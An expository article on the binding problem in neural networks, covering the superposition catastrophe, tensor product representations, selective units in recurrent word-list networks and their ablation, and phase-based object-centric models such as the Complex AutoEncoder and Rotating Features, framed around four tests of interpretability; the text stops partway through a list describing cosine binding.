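# The binding problem in neural networks, and whether object-centric representations make models easier to interpret

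## What the binding problem is, and what "easier to interpret" can mean

The binding problem is the problem of representing which features belong to the same object. Artificial neural networks commonly describe a scene through its features, with some units responding to red, others to round shapes, and others to leftward motion. A list of features is enough to describe one object but not two, because the same list can fit several different scenes. The problem also arises in language, where a model that processes "Ann paid Bob" must represent who paid and who received. The name comes from neuroscience, where how the brain binds features is still an open question. It is also a practical problem in artificial networks, since some of them fail to bind features correctly.

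The binding problem matters to interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Some networks have an object-centric representation, which is divided into separate parts that each describe one object in a common format. Such a representation may be easier to interpret than a collection of features that aren't grouped by object. But "easier to interpret" can refer to several claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

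### A red apple and a green pear

The usual illustration comes from *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020), a survey that shaped how machine learning researchers discuss the subject. It uses four units, for red, green, apple and pear, in that order. A red apple gives (1,0,1,0) and a green pear gives (0,1,0,1). When both are in one picture, adding their patterns gives (1,1,1,1).

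A green apple, (0,1,1,0), and a red pear, (1,0,0,1), also sum to (1,1,1,1). No later layer can distinguish the two scenes, however large it is, because it receives the same four numbers for both. This problem is called the superposition catastrophe. Adding the feature patterns of several objects destroys the information about which features belong together.

The ambiguity grows with the number of objects. Three objects with three different colours and three different shapes allow 6 pairings, and five objects with five of each allow 120. The ambiguity arises only when objects differ in at least two features. A red apple beside a red pear gives (2,0,1,1), which allows only one pairing because both objects are red. A network can therefore have this fault for a long time before anyone notices. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) attributes the field's neglect of the problem to its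 test sets. Many popular image collections show one object at a time, so a network only has to ignore the background. Convolutional networks also reduce the problem, because each of their feature detectors covers a small region of the image, which often contains only one object.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turned the loss into a quantity. They describe a scene with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code *F* marks which features are present, and the object code *O* marks which objects are present, where an object is a particular combination of features. Anyone who has *O* can work out *F*, but the reverse fails. The binding information in a representation *Z* is then the mutual information *I(O;Z)*, the number of bits by which *Z* reduces uncertainty about *O*. Some of that may come from plain feature detection, so they also define a stricter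 version that subtracts it:

$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z)$$

Suppose the two fruit scenes are equally likely. All four features are present in both, so *F* never varies and carries no information. *O* carries one bit, which identifies the pairing. The summed vector is the same in both scenes, so it doesn't carry that bit. A network with this code could answer "is anything red?" perfectly but do no better than chance on "is the apple red?".

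The binding problem therefore comes from the code, and a different code might avoid it. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) argues more generally that the problem results from how a visual system is built and is not inherent to vision.

### Two ways out, and what they cost

A crude fix is to use one unit for each combination: red apple, red pear, green apple and green pear. The first scene becomes (1,0,0,1) and the second (0,1,1,0). This works for four combinations, but the number of units needed multiplies with each added attribute.

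Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 units if each unit represents one feature, but 64 if each represents a combination. Adding eight sizes raises these numbers to 24 and 512. Most of the 512 combinations might never appear in training, and their units would then have learned nothing useful by the time one did appear. The combination code also has a drawback that matters more for interpretability, which is that objects no longer have a common format. Under the feature code, a red apple and a red pear share an active unit, so whatever the network learns about red things applies to both. Under the combination code, their patterns are (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0), which have no active unit in common. The network must then learn even whether two objects are the same colour separately for each pair of combinations.

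The tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990, takes another route. It binds two vectors by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other, which gives a matrix. Let red be (1,0) and green (0,1), and let apple be (1,0) and pear (0,1), with colours on the rows and shapes on the columns. The red apple and green pear give

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

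and the green apple and red pear give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The patterns are still added together, but the sums now differ. Multiplying each matrix from the left by the vector for red shows which object is red. The first matrix gives (1,0), the vector for apple, and the second gives (0,1), the vector for pear.

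Isn't this just the four combination units arranged in a square? With these vectors, yes. The difference appears once the vectors spread over several entries. Let red be (1,1) and green (1,−1), and likewise apple (1,1) and pear (1,−1). The two scenes become

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by the vector for red and dividing by 2, the vector's squared length, gives the vector for the red fruit, which is (1,1) for apple or (1,−1) for pear. But individual cells no longer stand for particular fruits. The top-left cell, for example, is 2 whichever fruit is red. A representation with perfect binding is therefore not necessarily transparent, because here all the information can be recovered, but only by someone who has the vectors for the colours and shapes.

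In exchange, the vectors can be learned, similar colours can have similar vectors, and the size of the matrix depends on the length of the vectors instead of the number of colours and shapes. That size is still the product of the two vectors' lengths, so two vectors of 100 entries make a matrix of 10,000 entries. Exact retrieval also requires the vectors used as queries to be linearly independent, so if each of eight colours can be a query, the colour vectors need at least eight dimensions.

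Greff and colleagues describe a version in which one vector, the role, marks the object and the other, the filler, describes it. If the apple has the role (1,0) and the pear has the role (0,1), the two rows of the matrix are (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1), which keeps the original descriptions separate. Each row is then a slot, one of a fixed number of vectors that hold one object each. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) covers a family of such algebraic codes and gives the superposition catastrophe as the reason they include a binding operation.

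### Rosenblatt's triangle and the argument from fixed routing

Rosenblatt (1961), who invented the perceptron, an early trainable network, gave an early example of the binding problem. He proposed an experiment with four response units in two pairs. The first pair gives (1,0) for a triangle and (0,1) for a square. The second gives (1,0) for anything in the top half of the field and (0,1) for anything in the bottom half. The experimenter trains the perceptron on single shapes, then shows it a triangle above a square. A perceptron with only forward connections could produce any mixture of the responses. Rosenblatt predicted that one with feedback from the response units would settle on either (1,0,1,0), triangle and top, or (0,1,0,1), square and bottom. It would describe one object consistently and ignore the other, and which one it described would depend on chance or noise. A follow-up experiment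 added a spoken word to steer the choice.

That is only a partial remedy, because it never represents both objects at once. Von der Malsburg's review of the field, *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, retells the example without the feedback. An output neuron that fires when "square" and "upper half" are both active also fires, wrongly, for a triangle above a square. People make the same kind of mistake when they see a display too briefly. Von der Malsburg, who coined the phrase "superposition catastrophe", also explained that the brain can't grow a cell for every combination because the number of combinations rises faster than the number of neurons.

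Von der Malsburg's own answer was timing. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* recounts that Peter Milner proposed in 1974 that cells separate their firing in time to signal which of them belong together. Von der Malsburg built his correlation theory of brain function (1981) on the same rationale. The cells for red and apple fire together, and the cells for green and pear fire together at another moment. Groups can form immediately without new units, even for a combination nobody has seen before. Von der Malsburg concedes a weakness: the groups have to take turns, and only a limited number of turns fit into a fraction of a second. Artificial networks that mark objects by phase build on this idea.

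Neuroscientists have not settled the matter since. *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, a 2026 Vision Sciences Society symposium, suggested that the field may be treating several binding problems as one. In one talk, JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu compared people with convolutional networks. In the human visual areas they studied, mostly the same regions encoded colour and form, but independently. In the networks, the coding became more conjunctive from layer to layer, closer to having a separate unit for each combination of features. In another talk, the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that vision binds features in more than one way, and that attributing them to a common object is only one of these. Researchers looking for a binding mechanism inside a model may therefore find more than one.

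Greff and colleagues split the machine learning version of the problem into three parts. Segregation is forming objects from raw input, such as deciding which pixels belong to the apple. Representation is keeping those objects separate, in a common format, so that their features don't interfere. Composition is relating the objects to each other, for instance judging that the apple is heavier than the pear, and reasoning with the result. The fruit example concerns representation. A network could fail at representation even if it segments an image well, or keep objects separate even if it segmented them wrongly.

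They also argued, in outline, that an ordinary network lacks the means to bind. On their account, generalising as people do requires reusable parts, and these require separate object representations, which a network has to form afresh for each new scene. To do that, it has to send information to different places depending on the scene. But in an ordinary network, the architecture and weights largely determine where information goes, and both are fixed after training.

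The last step of this diagnosis is open to question because transformers, the dominant architecture of the time, were already a partial exception. Their central operation, attention, uses the input to determine where information should go. Greff and colleagues called this a kind of soft variable binding, but objected that it computes every possible message between parts before weighting them. They still thought larger networks and more data alone were unlikely to produce object representations. They allowed that scaling might be enough for language, but were pessimistic about learning from raw perception.

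That was a reasonable position in 2020, but *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) finds that it does, at least when binding means identifying which image patches belong together. The pessimism is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on each kind of network. It was also mainly about generalisation. Interpretability is a further question, and answering it requires defining some terms.

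### Reading the inside of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models, processes its input as tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. The model carries each token through its layers as a vector, a list of numbers often hundreds or thousands long. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model scores the others for relevance, then adds in their information in proportion to the scores. Every layer adds its output to the token's vector, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

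As long as the apple and the pear occupy different tokens, their features stay separate without any extra mechanism. When the model combines information about both in a single token, such as one that summarises the whole image, it is summing patterns again and needs another mechanism to keep track of which features belong to which fruit.

Researchers often find that a property corresponds to a feature direction, and the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. To test whether activations encode a property, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the dimensions. A quadratic probe can also multiply pairs of dimensions, which can be necessary for detecting binding. For example, a model might tag each word +1 or −1 and give equal tags to words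 that belong together. No weighted sum of two tags separates the matching pairs, (+1,+1) and (−1,−1), from the mismatched pairs, (+1,−1) and (−1,+1). The product of the tags does separate them, because it is +1 for every matching pair and −1 for every mismatched pair.

Probes only observe activations, while an intervention changes, swaps or removes part of them as the model runs, to see whether the output changes as predicted. If the tags do the binding, swapping the tags of "red" and "green" should make the model answer that the apple is green.

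### The other superposition

Interpretability researchers use "superposition" in a different sense. Feature superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, in overlapping directions. For example, a plane can hold three features as directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. When two are active, each of them reads 0.5 and the inactive one reads −1, so it is still easy to tell which two are active. When all three are active, the vectors cancel to zero, the same result as when none are. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once.

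Feature superposition can obscure which features are present, while the superposition catastrophe can obscure which features belong together. The fruit code lost the pairing even though it had four units for four features, with no overlap. A lone red apple can't have its features paired wrongly, even if they are stored in overlapping directions, because there is no other object. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, explains that the older idea of spreading information over many units combines superposition with composition, which means describing a thing by several independent features. The fruit code is compositional in this sense, which is why it can lose track of which features belong to which fruit.

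The two problems may still make each other worse. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of models that process images together with text, proposes that shared neurons weaken binding. If one neuron responds to both "red" and "square", the model might confuse a red circle with a green square. This is a hypothesis, and showing that neurons are shared would not by itself establish that sharing causes the confusion. It implies that a tool for separating overlapping directions, such as a sparse autoencoder, could in principle help with binding. But the tool could also produce a clean list of features without showing which object each one belongs to.

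### Why separate parts might help, and why they might not

The fruit example shows why object-centric representations might make a model easier to interpret. The summed vector (1,1,1,1) includes an apple unit and two colour units, so someone inspecting it can't tell which colour belongs to the apple. They also can't edit the vector to turn the apple green and leave the pear alone, because the scene with the colours swapped has the same vector. If each object has its own vector, they can inspect the apple by looking at its vector, and they can change its colour entry from red to green without affecting the pear.

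A common format also helps, because one decoder for colour can serve every object, so a reader who has worked out the format once can apply it everywhere. More generally, Anthropic, the AI company that published Olah's note, holds that understanding neural networks requires breaking their representations into independent components, because otherwise there are too many combinations to examine. Objects are an obvious candidate for such components.

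However, a vector that represents only one object may still be unreadable, because separating objects doesn't determine how each vector encodes its object's properties. A slot with 64 numbers could represent one object perfectly, with colour, size and position each spread across all 64. The rotated matrix above is a smaller example of this.

A network may also divide a scene into different objects than a person would. Greff and colleagues give the example of stacked chairs, where the stack is the useful object when moving them to another room, but the individual chair is when counting them. A model that represents each stack as one object has no vector for a single chair. Someone who expects one may conclude that the model doesn't separate objects, or may label a vector "chair" when it represents something else.

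*Relational Composition* (2024) raises a deeper worry. In some binding mechanisms, the model marks an entity and its attribute as a pair by attaching the same arbitrary tag, called a binding ID, to both. A method for finding features might turn up the tag's vector, but the tag has no meaning in terms of the model's inputs or outputs. A search restricted to meaningful directions could therefore skip the tags and miss the relations. In such cases, good binding makes a model harder to interpret by the usual method, though researchers can still study the tags by swapping them and checking whether the model pairs entities with different attributes.

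Both cases rest on plausible reasoning about what a representation ought to allow, and they still need to be tested. Greff and colleagues argue for object representations because they expect better generalisation, which is a separate benefit, so their survey isn't evidence that such representations are easier to interpret.

### Four tests

"Easier to interpret" can stand for any of four findings. They call for different experiments, and a representation can pass one and fail another.

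1. *Decoding: a probe can recover the property from the activations.* For binding, the property has to be the pairing, since a probe that detects red and detects apples has shown nothing about red apples. A success shows that the information is there. A failure shows less, because the probe may be too weak: Huang and colleagues prove that a probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can never fall below the true remaining uncertainty, so a poor probe makes a representation look emptier than it is. A single score can also hide a lot. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal for "these two image patches belong to the same object" weakens steadily as the patches lie further apart, down to a floor above zero. The overall accuracy is high and gives no hint of this.

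2. *Causal use: changing the representation changes the output as predicted.* Information can sit in a network without affecting anything it does. Passing this test takes an intervention aimed at the binding itself, with a definite prediction (swap the tags, and the model should swap the colours), and preferably a control in which an equally large change elsewhere leaves the pairing alone. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* includes among its limitations that it establishes no causal relationship between binding and performance on later tasks. That is a pass on decoding with this test left open.

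3. *Human understanding: people can grasp the representation, or predict the model from it.* This one needs people, or at least a procedure that stands in for them honestly. Shown the parts, can they name what each one holds on examples that nobody picked for the purpose? Can they forecast the model's answer on a new input better than people who see only the input? A tidy picture of one slot per object is suggestive, but plenty of tidy pictures have gone with wrong explanations. The coat-check tags could pass the causal test with ease and baffle everyone who looks at them one by one.

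4. *Fault-finding: the representation helps someone find or fix an error.* Suppose a model reports a green apple where there is a red one. Does the representation show whether the model saw the wrong colour or attached the right colour to the wrong fruit? Can an engineer then correct that pairing without damaging the rest? The fair comparison is with whatever the engineer would have done otherwise, such as checking the outputs or training the model on more examples of mixed fruit. If that works as well for less effort, the representation may be easy to read and still not be worth much as a tool.

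## Recurrent networks trained to remember several words at once

An early experiment connected the binding problem to units that a person can interpret. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and three colleagues at the University of Bristol trained networks to remember lists of words. The more words a network had to remember at once, the more of its units came to respond to a single word or letter, although nobody had designed them to do so.

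In a localist code, each unit stands for one thing, so an active "apple" unit means only apple. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Psychologists who modelled the mind with neural networks mostly favoured distributed codes, because similar things get similar patterns and what the network learns about one carries over to the other. Neuroscientists, however, kept finding very selective neurons, beginning in 1969 with a macaque neuron that responded to images of hands. Bowers wanted to know what such neurons might be useful for.

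### One word or seven

Martin (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, describes the experiment in detail. The recurrent network read a list one word at a time and fed its previous state back into itself at each step. Everything it remembered had to fit into the state of 200 hidden units. The words were syllables such as "ban" and "cis", each made from one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. After the last word, the network had to switch on the output unit for every word in the list, in any order. Separate networks learned lists of one, three, five or seven words, from a vocabulary of either 30 or 300.

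To measure selectivity, the researchers showed a trained network single words and recorded each hidden unit's activation, from 0 to 1. A unit's score for a word was its activation for that word minus its highest activation for any other word. If "ban" gave 0.8 and the next highest word gave 0.25, the score was 0.55. A unit's score for a letter was its lowest activation for any word with the letter minus its highest activation for any word without it. The researchers called a unit localist if its score passed 0.5, and they also counted units that switched off for one item. This measure is strict because one exceptional word can ruin a unit's score for a letter.

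With a vocabulary of 30 words, every network learned to recall its lists perfectly. The networks developed units for individual words, and more of these units appeared when the lists were longer or when the input codes for different words overlapped more. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had their own unit.

With 300 words there were more words than hidden units, and no word units appeared. The networks developed letter units instead:

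| Words per list | Accuracy | Letter units (average of five networks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

### Why a full memory favours dedicated units

Suppose a network has four hidden units and represents "ban" as (1,1,0,0), "bop" as (0,0,1,1), "cis" as (1,0,1,0) and "mow" as (0,1,0,1). Every unit responds to two words, so no single unit's activity identifies a word. But the four patterns differ, so a network that holds one word at a time can recall each word correctly. Random starting weights tend to produce mixed patterns like these, and once the network's answers are right, training doesn't push it to separate them.

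If a network remembers two words by adding their patterns in the hidden state, "ban" with "bop" gives (1,1,1,1), and so does "cis" with "mow", so the output layer can't produce the correct output for both lists. Training on these errors changes the weights until the sums differ, and giving each word its own unit is one way to do that. The first list then gives (1,1,0,0) and the second (0,0,1,1), and no other pair gives either sum. A vocabulary of 30 words allows more than two million different lists of seven, all of which need different states, and dedicated units provide them.

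A real recurrent network transforms the old state at every step instead of just adding to it. Even in the simple example, the ambiguity can be removed without dedicated units, by keeping the original mixed patterns and adding a fifth unit that responds to both "ban" and "bop". Its value is 2 for the first list and 0 for the second. The other four pairs already had distinct sums, so this one mixed unit is enough. Training a network to hold several items favors states that stay distinct, but it doesn't necessarily produce readable units.

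### Comparing words and recalling new ones

Greff and colleagues cite the 2014 result as an example of a network that gives up too much to avoid the superposition catastrophe. Word units, like a unit for "red apple", lack a common format. "Ban" and "bop" start with the same letter, but their units don't reflect this. Greff and colleagues also want a representation to accommodate new combinations of features, and a new word has no unit.

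This objection mostly doesn't apply to letter units. "Ban" and "bop" both activate the unit for b, and a new word is a new combination of familiar letters. But letter units bring back the binding problem, with letters as the features and words as the objects. For example, remembering "ban" and "cis" together activates the same letter units as remembering "can" and "bis".

The other hidden units must therefore have carried much of the binding. A list of three words with no repeated letters allows 36 ways of pairing the letters. If the 300 words are a random sample of the 1,000, on average one or two of the 35 wrong pairings contain only words in the vocabulary. Yet the networks reached 95% accuracy on lists of three with an average of only six letter units, so the units that a person could label were not enough to determine which words were in memory.

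Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, tested new words directly. Their network had to recall lists in order. It also spelled its answers out letter by letter, so it could in principle produce a word it had never seen. They looked for letter units with a score above 0.1:

| Training | Vocabulary | Letter units | Recall of new words |
|---|---|---|---|
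| One word at a time | 30 | 0 | 81% |
| One word at a time | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Lists of up to nine | 30 | 0 | almost none |
| Lists of up to nine | 300 | 33 | close to that of familiar words |

They explain the third row by suggesting that the network learned to guess. When a blend of patterns was ambiguous, it produced the familiar words that fitted best, which works well for familiar words but fails on unfamiliar ones. With 300 words, too many familiar lists fitted each blend for guessing to work. The network then developed letter units, and with them the ability to recall new words.

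Bowers and colleagues tested whether difficulty alone could explain the selective units in the fourth condition. They made the one-word task harder by shrinking the hidden layer from 200 units to as few as 10. The smallest network needed ten million training trials, but no unit in it passed 0.5, which is good evidence for their account. The third row fits that account less well. The 2014 networks with 30 words had developed a unit for most of those words, but the networks in this row developed none and still remembered familiar lists well.

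### A replication that failed

Martin tried to repeat the 2014 experiment in newer software. Networks whose settings most closely matched the originals did not learn the task. With other settings, networks learned it about as well as the original ones, but no unit in any trained network reached a score of 0.5. Even with a much more lenient threshold, longer lists did not produce more selective units. Martin also tried LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they store and forget. These recalled 98% of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary but had no letter-selective units.

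Martin then measured untrained networks and found nearly as many mildly selective units as in the trained ones. When the starting weights came from the wide range used in 2014, one untrained network contained a word unit with a score of 0.498, just short of the localist threshold, so a unit can apparently look like a word detector by chance.

Martin never got the original settings to work, and says that starting weights can't explain why the 2014 networks had more selective units for longer lists. The thesis doesn't refute the 2014 result, but it suggests that the result depends on details of training that have little to do with binding. The ordered-recall result is better supported. Bowers and colleagues reran it five times and found letter units in the same condition every time. They also reran three earlier models, and the two that could recall new syllables had selective units, while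 the one that failed on new items had none above 0.5. All of these models are closely related, though, and the LSTMs show that a different recurrent network can do the task without such units.

More recent work on recurrent memory also finds that networks can store items without giving each its own unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Sharma and colleagues in which a network must reproduce the input from a fixed number of steps earlier. Much of their analysis concerns networks with two hidden units, where past inputs have to share space through feature superposition. Part of the analysis assumes that few values are present at once, whereas a list of seven words fills the memory every time, so the two findings needn't conflict.

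### Does a selective unit matter to the output?

A selective unit is easy to read. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) describes a unit whose activations for one class are clearly separate from those for all other classes, so its activation alone shows whether that class is present. To check whether the output depends on such a unit, researchers usually remove it, which is called ablation.

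Bowers and colleagues removed each of their selective units in turn and tested the network on all 1,000 words, one at a time. The network still got at least 99% of the words without the unit's letter right, but it failed on 25% of the words with the letter on average. Removing one unit out of 200 therefore mainly affected words containing its letter, as we would expect if the unit was labeled correctly.

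The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Removing one unit for the letter i made the network fail on every word with an i. Removing another, with a nearly perfect score of 0.99, did nothing. Backup units explain some of these cases, but the network's only unit for x was also dispensable, despite a score of 0.86. Bowers and colleagues published the figures for every unit. Among the 29 units that signalled a letter by switching on, those that were easiest to read mattered less. Removing one of the eight with scores above 0.7 caused failures 10% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the other 21.

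A larger dispute about image classifiers followed. As Martin recounts, Morcos and colleagues (2018) removed units from three classifiers and found no sign that the selective units mattered more to overall accuracy; in one classifier, they mattered less. Morcos and colleagues warned that explanations built on highly selective units might mislead. Zhou and colleagues (2018) objected that overall accuracy was the wrong measure, because a selective unit might matter a lot to one class but hardly at all to the total. They found that a unit's selectivity helped predict which class would lose accuracy when the unit was removed.

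Martin tested this on a small classifier with ten classes and 704 units. In fewer than 20% of cases, disabling a unit reduced accuracy most on the class that unit was most selective for. Random guessing would pick the right class 10% of the time. Selectivity therefore gave some information about a unit's function, but labelling units by it would usually have named the wrong class.

Ablation has its own weakness, since it can make a unit look irrelevant even if changing that unit is enough to steer the network's output. Radford and colleagues (2017) found a single unit, out of 4,096 in a language model, that predicted whether a product review was positive with 92% accuracy. Setting it high or low made the network write positive or negative reviews. But when Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the unit, they lost very little accuracy, because the same information was spread through the rest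 of the network.

*Temporal superposition in RNNs* describes how researchers have since shifted much of their attention from specialised neurons to overlapping directions. With directions, as with neurons, researchers still have to check whether a readable feature affects the output.

### Letters decoded, binding untested

The word-list networks come closest to passing the first two of the four tests. Their selective units let a reader decode a letter, or in the small-vocabulary networks of 2014 a whole word. But the researchers measured this by showing single words, so there was nothing to pair wrongly. Martin, who recorded units at every position in a list, found that only about a third of the mildly selective units in the first experiment kept the same meaning throughout. A unit that represents n at the first word may represent something else by the third. Features can therefore be decoded,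 but it remains unproven that their pairings can be decoded when several words are in memory.

The ablations partly pass the test of causal use, again for letters. They show that removing a unit harms the right words, but not how badly. A test of binding would change the hidden state of a network holding "ban" and "cis" in a way that should make it answer "can" and "bis". Neither Bowers and colleagues' ablations nor Martin's replication included such a test. They also didn't test human understanding or fault-finding. The researchers read the labels off their own plots and scores, and nobody used a letter unit to repair a wrong answer.

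## Networks that mark objects by phase

The word-list networks had readable units for letters, but nothing readable showed which letters belonged to the same word. Another family of networks stores this grouping separately, in an angle called the phase, which each unit has in addition to its usual activation. Units with the same phase count as one object. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers still dispute whether the brain works this way.

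### Neurons that fire together

Von der Malsburg's proposal that the brain groups features by timing gained support from experiments in 1989. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* describes how Charles Gray and Wolf Singer recorded from the visual cortex of cats as bars of light moved across their view. Groups of cells fired in a shared rhythm at gamma frequencies, roughly 30 to 100 cycles per second. Later that year, the same group found cells 2 to 7 millimetres apart that fired together with almost no delay, although they responded to different parts of the visual field. The synchrony was strongest when a single bar crossed both parts.

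*Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, which favours the hypothesis, describes a result closer to the binding problem. When two overlapping contours move in different directions, the neurons that respond to them split into two groups. Each neuron fires in synchrony with others in its group but shows no millisecond-scale correlation with neurons in the other group.

The best-known critique came from Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon in 1999. *Phasor Agents* (2026) summarizes them as arguing that gamma synchrony is neither necessary nor sufficient for binding. The hypothesis also doesn't explain how the brain works out which features belong together. Synchrony could signal to later neurons that red belongs with apple, but it might only be the result of whatever process grouped them.

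Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain uses synchrony to bind features into objects. *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* (Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues, 2025) cites recent work on both sides. Pieter Roelfsema argued in 2023 that neurons form groups by firing faster, without needing to oscillate or synchronise, while work by Pascal Fries from the same year supports a functional role for synchrony. That role may be something other than binding. According to *Surface color and predictability determine contextual modulation of V1 firing*, later theories emphasised that synchrony regulates communication between groups of neurons. Gamma synchrony is well documented, but its role in binding is unproven. An artificial network can mark objects by phase whether or not the brain does.

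### A strength and an angle

Artificial versions usually replace the timing of spikes with a complex number, which we can picture as an arrow. Its length, or magnitude, shows how strongly a feature is present, and its angle shows which object the feature belongs to.

The four fruit units are again in the order red, green, apple, pear. If one object has the angle 0° and the other 180°, their arrows point right and left, and we can write them as 1 and −1. A red apple with a green pear gives (1,−1,1,−1), and a green apple with a red pear gives (1,−1,−1,1). The lengths are (1,1,1,1) in both cases, as in the ambiguous code, but the angles distinguish the two scenes.

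Only the differences between angles matter. Turning all four arrows by 50° leaves the same features paired, so a reader can interpret one unit's angle only by comparing it to another's. An angle also doesn't stand for a particular kind of object. In the digit-reading network that Muzellec and colleagues trained, a 9 has one phase in one image and a different phase in the next.

### The Complex AutoEncoder

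An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Complex AutoEncoder, which uses arrows in every layer. Each pixel enters as an arrow whose length is the pixel's brightness and whose angle is zero. Training compares only the lengths of the output arrows with the original image, without object labels or any direct constraint on the angles.

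Each layer combines its inputs in two ways. It multiplies the arrows by the layer's weights and adds them, which gives a new arrow *ψ*. It also applies the same weights to the lengths alone, which gives a number *χ*. Leaving out some learned offsets, the output's magnitude is the average

$$m=\tfrac12|\psi|+\tfrac12\chi$$

and its angle is the angle of *ψ* plus a learned shift.

Suppose a unit has two inputs of size 1, each with weight 1. If they are in phase, both *|ψ|* and *χ* are 2, so the output is 2. If they have opposite phases, they cancel and *|ψ|* is 0, but *χ* is still 2, so the output is 1, the same as for one input alone. With *ψ* alone, the output would be 0, and a feature of one object would erase a feature of the other.

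Two equal and opposite inputs leave the output without a direction, so three inputs make a clearer example. With two at 0° and one at 180°, *|ψ|* is 1 and *χ* is 3. The output has magnitude 2 and points to 0°, as if the third input were absent. An input's contribution shrinks gradually as its angle moves away from that of the others.

This partly meets a requirement set out by Greff and colleagues, who argued that binding needs information to travel by different routes in different scenes. The weights are fixed after training, but the phase angles determine which inputs have an effect.

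*OrthoRF* (Touska, Fagginger Auer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in this line, explains why the angles would come to follow objects. The parts of one object are good predictors of each other. If their arrows cancelled, the network would lose information it needs for the reconstruction, so training tends to align the arrows.

Löwe and colleagues tested the network on small greyscale images. They scored it with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the model's grouping of pixels with the true one. A perfect match scores 1, and a grouping no better than chance scores about 0. The scores below exclude the background and any areas where objects overlap. The table also covers Slot Attention, which gives each object its own vector, and an older method by David Reichert and Thomas Serre, which trains an ordinary network and adds phases only at test time.

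| Objects in the image | Complex AutoEncoder | Slot Attention | Phases added after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Three shapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| A handwritten digit and a shape | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Slot Attention's collapse in the last row is weak evidence against slots, because Touska and colleagues attribute it to digits too large for the model's field of view and to the model's trouble with greyscale images.

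The gating rule was essential. When Löwe and colleagues removed *χ*, the score on two shapes fell from 1.00 to 0.07. The network could also separate only a few objects at once, scoring 0.67 with four shapes in each image. It scored 0.97 with two shapes drawn from a set of five, so the difficulty came mainly from the number of objects in an image, and less from the number of kinds. Two objects can have opposite phases, 180° apart, but four evenly spaced objects are only 90° from their neighbours, where the gating is much weaker.

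### More directions for more objects

*Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2023) replaces each complex number with a vector of *n* numbers. The vector's length still shows the strength of a feature, and its direction shows which object the feature belongs to. This leaves more room to separate objects, because the directions lie on a sphere rather than a circle.

A layer's activations then form a matrix with *n* rows and one column per feature. This is close to a tensor product representation, with the direction as the role and the feature strengths as the filler.

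On images of four shapes, Rotating Features scored 0.67 with two dimensions and 0.99 with six. It also separated ten shapes in one image, with a score of 0.96. Löwe and colleagues had made those images as easy as possible by giving every object its own colour and depth. On colour images without depth, the model tended to group different shapes that had the same colour.

For photographs, the model ran on features from DINO, a vision transformer that other researchers had trained without labels. Its score was the mean best overlap, which matches each true object with the predicted region that overlaps it most and averages those overlaps. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, Rotating Features scored 0.41, compared with 0.36 for clustering the DINO features directly and 0.25 for dividing the image into rectangles. On raw pixels, Rotating Features scored only 0.28, so the step from toy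 images to photographs depended heavily on DINO.

The gating rule was hard to understand, because averaging *|ψ|* with *χ* doesn't show directly how much each input counts. Löwe, Locatello and Welling (2024), in *Binding Dynamics in Rotating Features*, proposed a more explicit rule called cosine binding:

1. Add the weighted inputs to get a provisional output.
2. Measure how closely each input's direction matches that output, on a scale from 0 for opposite to 1 for identical.
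3. Multiply each input's weight by its match, and add the inputs again.

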